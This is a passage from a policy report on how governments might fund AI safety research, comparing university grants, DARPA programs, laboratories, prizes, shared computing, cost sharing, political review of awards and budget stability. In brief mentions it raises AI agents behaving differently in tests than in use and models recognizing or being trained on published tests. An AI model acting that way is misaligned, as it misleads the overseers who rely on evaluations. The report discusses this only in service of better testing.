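so they rise by 4%. The monitor reduces the total only if use grows by less than 25%. Even then, the extra jobs have benefits, and an agent might make fewer errors than the employee who used to do the work. For a self-driving car that is safer than a human driver, more use is part of how the research saves lives. The objection is more serious for systems that could cause a catastrophe, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare.

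Safety money that went to capability research by mistake would add little to what companies already spend. Anthropic alone spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, so an entire $100 million safety program would equal about one day of that spending. The same $100 million might increase federal safety research by a third. But a discovery's effect doesn't depend on how much it cost, and one like training on human judgments could speed up the whole industry.

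A funder can screen for this, as NSF did in its program on safe learning-enabled systems. An agency could ask applicants to:

- explain whether a developer would want the method if it had no effect on safety
- test the method's effect on ordinary performance as well as on accidents
- say which results might help someone build a stronger model, and how they would handle them.

Tests, monitors and ways to contain a model would usually pass review, but methods for training models would need a closer look. For the few projects with a serious side effect, the agency could let researchers share details only with people who need them. It should do this rarely, because secret results produce few spillovers, which are the main reason for public funding.

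### Grants to university teams

University grants suit basic questions with many possible answers, such as why learned systems fail on unfamiliar inputs. These grants fail when the work needs equipment or data that a university doesn't have, or when reviewers all prefer the same safe idea. ImageNet, a federal project that gave researchers a huge set of labeled pictures, shows how widely the benefits of public funding can spread. Stanford researchers call it a cornerstone of modern AI in their advice to the White House, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). However, like much of the best-known public research on computing, it mainly made AI more capable rather than safer.

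In their memo for fiscal 2028, Kratsios and Vought want agencies to offer more "fast grants" for early experiments. Applicants would write only a few pages and get an answer in less than a month. These grants would suit sudden discoveries, such as the summer's incidents with AI agents, because a university team could start trying to reproduce the behavior while the models were still in use. They are too small to fund a trial on a fleet of vehicles. The memo also suggests "golden tickets", which let one reviewer recommend an unusual proposal that a panel would probably reject.

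Kratsios and Vought recommend grants of five years or more for bigger problems, with all the money set aside in the first year. They name the NIH Director's Pioneer Award as a model. A long grant lets a scientist spend two years on an approach that may not work. It can also tie up money in a poor idea, so they want regular reviews and the power to withdraw funding.

Some problems need more people than one professor can supervise. A study of whether AI agents behave the same way in tests and in use might need statisticians, security engineers and people who know how an accounts department works. NSF's new X-Labs fit this kind of work, and Kratsios and Vought see a particular need for coordinated teams of 10 to 100 people. The risk is that an organization of 100 people will look for reasons to continue after its original problem is solved. X-Labs are too new for us to know whether they avoid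 this.

### DARPA programs and government laboratories

A DARPA program suits a problem that experts can turn into a demanding technical goal, with several teams trying different methods on the same machines. Assured Autonomy, DARPA's program on learning-enabled vehicles, is a good example. Even a program that produces a useful prototype can fail after its funding ends if no company or other agency turns the prototype into a dependable tool.

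Government laboratories are better at work that has no end date, such as keeping tests fair and up to date. NIST compares companies' software in its Face Recognition Vendor Test and publishes the rankings, which gives the companies a reason to improve. Watney recommended a similar system for measuring bias and errors in AI models. Such a system would be harder to run for AI agents, because developers could train a model on the published tests, and a model might recognize the tests. NIST would have to keep some tests secret and replace them often. A laboratory can also fall behind the technology if it can't hire people who understand the newest models.

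An agency that buys research from small companies also has to decide how narrowly to define what it wants. The Air Force used to hold competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for the silver paint on aircraft. From 2018 it also held open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the Air Force might need. Howell and her colleagues found that winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a company's technology, and also led to more venture capital and patents. Winning a narrow competition had no measurable effect on any of these.

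An agency funding safety research could ask for a test that predicts how often an AI agent will make serious errors in real use, and let applicants choose the method. It should still set the standard of proof in advance, since companies may otherwise prefer an easy test.

### Prizes

A prize works when anyone can see whether a team has succeeded. In 2004, DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a long course through the Mojave Desert, and no entry got even eight miles. The next year, a Stanford team finished and won $2 million. DARPA paid nothing for the failed designs, and some participants later helped build the self-driving car industry.

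Safety is hard to define as a goal for a prize competition. A drone could win by landing safely in 100 out of 100 trials after losing a motor, but by the 3/n rule, this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate in that test is below about 3%. A team could also build a drone that passes the test but is dangerous in other ways. Prizes also favor teams that can afford to work until the prize money arrives.

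Kratsios and Vought say that prizes should attract at least $3 of private money for every federal dollar, so a $10 million prize should attract at least $30 million. This ratio does not measure how much research the prize adds. If the teams had planned to spend the $30 million anyway, the prize would meet the target without adding any research.

The target could also rule out the most useful research. In the earlier example of five drone makers, a $10 million testing method would save each company $3 million. A single company would contribute just under $3 million if the government paid the rest, or about 40 cents per federal dollar. The ratio is low because the other companies share the benefit, which is also why the project needs public money. Reaching 3 to 1 would require several companies to pool $7.5 million, and each would rather let the others pay.

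### Shared computing and access to models

A university team with a good idea for monitoring AI agents may lack the computing power or data to test it. The proposed National AI Research Resource would provide both. It would best suit work on open-weight models that are too large for a university's own machines. Taufer and colleagues wrote that, as of 2025, Congress had not fully authorized or funded it. The CREATE AI Act, which a House committee has approved, would establish the resource in law.

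During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Department of Energy made its supercomputers available for research on the virus and possible drugs. The Stanford advice to the White House cites this as evidence that shared computing can produce results quickly. But the machines already existed, and everyone agreed on the problem. Taufer and colleagues warn that chips bought in a one-time purchase would soon become obsolete, and that users also need training and support staff.

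The sums are also small compared with what industry spends. A $100 million budget would equal about one month of what Anthropic probably spends on computing for safety. If an agency divided that budget among 1,000 teams, each would get $100,000, enough for many small experiments but not for studying how a frontier model changes during training. Unless the agency reserved a share for safety, most of the computing power would probably go to other uses of AI.

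More chips would not give researchers access to closed models. Watney suggested that agencies fund secure ways to share models and work out who should see which version. The Stanford researchers want legal protection for outsiders who look for faults in good faith, including a promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute them. This protection would cost very little, but it would help only people who test a model from the outside.

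### When companies pay part of the cost

Kratsios and Vought want companies, foundations and states to pay a larger share of the cost of federal research, so that public money adds to private money rather than replacing it. Cost sharing shows that someone outside government values the work. AI companies could also contribute computing power and knowledge of their newest models. But a company may pay only for research whose findings it can use or would like to hear.

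Howell and four colleagues studied what happened at 22 universities when federal funding fell and researchers relied more on companies. A researcher's chance of founding a high-tech company fell by almost half, while the chance of being an inventor on a patent doubled. Researchers also published less, particularly basic research and papers in leading journals. These changes occurred partly because companies used contracts to claim the results, which federal agencies usually leave to the researchers. In safety research, a similar shift would mean more tools for one company's products and fewer public tests.

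An agency can take a company's money and still limit the company's influence. It could choose the topics and reviewers and guarantee researchers' right to publish in the contract. Open Philanthropy paid for part of NSF's safety program, and a group of AI companies could do the same through a shared fund, so that no company would know which project its money supported. Watney also suggested having technical experts from industry review proposals. They might notice that a plan is out of date, but they should not judge work that could embarrass their employer or help a competitor.

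### Political review of individual awards

In 2026 the Office of Management and Budget proposed new rules for all federal grants. Political appointees would have to review every discretionary award before an agency issued it, and could not simply defer to the scientists who had judged the proposals. Agencies could also end a grant that no longer matched their priorities or the national interest, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Comment RE* (2026). They can now end a grant for reasons such as rule violations, poor progress or a funding cut by Congress.

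The government's aims include one set of rules for all agencies, less bureaucracy and more public trust. The Federation shares several of these aims and agrees that scientific review has become slow and risk-averse. Another argument for the change is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president whose officials waste money but not a panel of professors who keep funding their own specialty.

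The Federation objects that the review would have no deadline, no clear standards and no appeal. A university that wins a four-year grant hires staff and admits students expecting the money to last, but under the rule it could lose the grant through no fault of its own. Some researchers would stop applying. The Federation also criticizes limits on work with foreign partners and on paying journals' publication fees. If the government keeps the review, the Federation wants appointees to decide within 30 days, use criteria published in advance and explain each refusal in writing. It also wants 90 days' notice and a right of appeal before a grant ends.

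Safety research would be especially exposed to political interference, because its results can embarrass a company with friends in government or contradict an administration's view of AI. An appointee could undermine a study of a favored company's agent without rejecting it, by delaying it until the company had replaced the model. Elected officials can openly set priorities for a whole program, as the White House does in its yearly memos, without choosing among individual proposals. Congress has blocked the rule for now through a temporary spending law.

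### Stop-start budgets

Congress doubled the NIH budget between 1998 and 2003 and then kept it roughly flat. Freeman and Van Reenen found that the rapid growth and sudden slowdown caused serious problems for biomedical researchers and did little to make scientific careers more attractive. When an agency cuts the number of awards, scientists send in more proposals to improve their chances, which gives reviewers more work for fewer grants. Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady growth towards a chosen share of GDP, with temporary "bridge" funding for good laboratories between grants.

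The same thing could happen to AI safety if Congress responded to an accident by approving a very large budget and lost interest two years later. A student who started a doctorate during the boom would probably finish it after the jobs had gone. NSF's unspent funds in 2026 show that a laboratory can face a funding gap even when Congress has provided the money.

Paying for whole grants at the start offers some protection if Congress later ends a program. With $100 million a year, an agency could start 100 five-year projects at once and give each one $1 million a year. If Congress ended the program after three years, all 100 would be unfinished. If the agency instead started 20 projects a year and set aside the full $5 million for each, the same $300 million would fully fund 60 projects. But only 20 projects would start in the first year, which is a real drawback in a field that needs to try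 many ideas quickly.

### How to judge a program after five years

Five years is too short to detect an effect on national road deaths or productivity, and a count of papers would not show whether anyone used them. An agency could learn more if it planned the evaluation before making the first award.

Kratsios and Vought want agencies to track the applicants who narrowly missed a grant as well as the winners. An agency could then estimate additionality directly. If 35 of 50 near misses went ahead with other money, about 70% of the research would probably have happened anyway, and the program would be close to the 30% column in the table. The agency would need to check that these projects had not shrunk or dropped the part that competitors could use.

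The agency could make the comparison even fairer by holding a lottery among proposals that reviewers rated about equally. But with a small program, it could detect only large effects. With 50 winners and 50 near misses, an agency could barely detect a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of projects whose methods companies adopt, and a rise from 20% to 25% could easily be due to chance.

Congress could ask for five other results:

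- **Use:** how many companies, regulators or independent assessors use a method from the program, excluding those paid to try it
- **Accuracy:** how closely the program's safety tests predicted errors or crashes in real use
- **Openness:** what share of projects published their results and data, including the failures
- **People:** how many researchers entered the field because of the program, and how many only moved from another safety job
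- **Side effects:** how many projects did more for capability than for safety, in the judgment of reviewers with no stake in them.

Accuracy deserves the most weight for a program on testing, because a test that many companies use can still be wrong. The agency should also decide at the start which results would lead it to close the program. In the example above, it might close the program if additionality turned out well below 48%.
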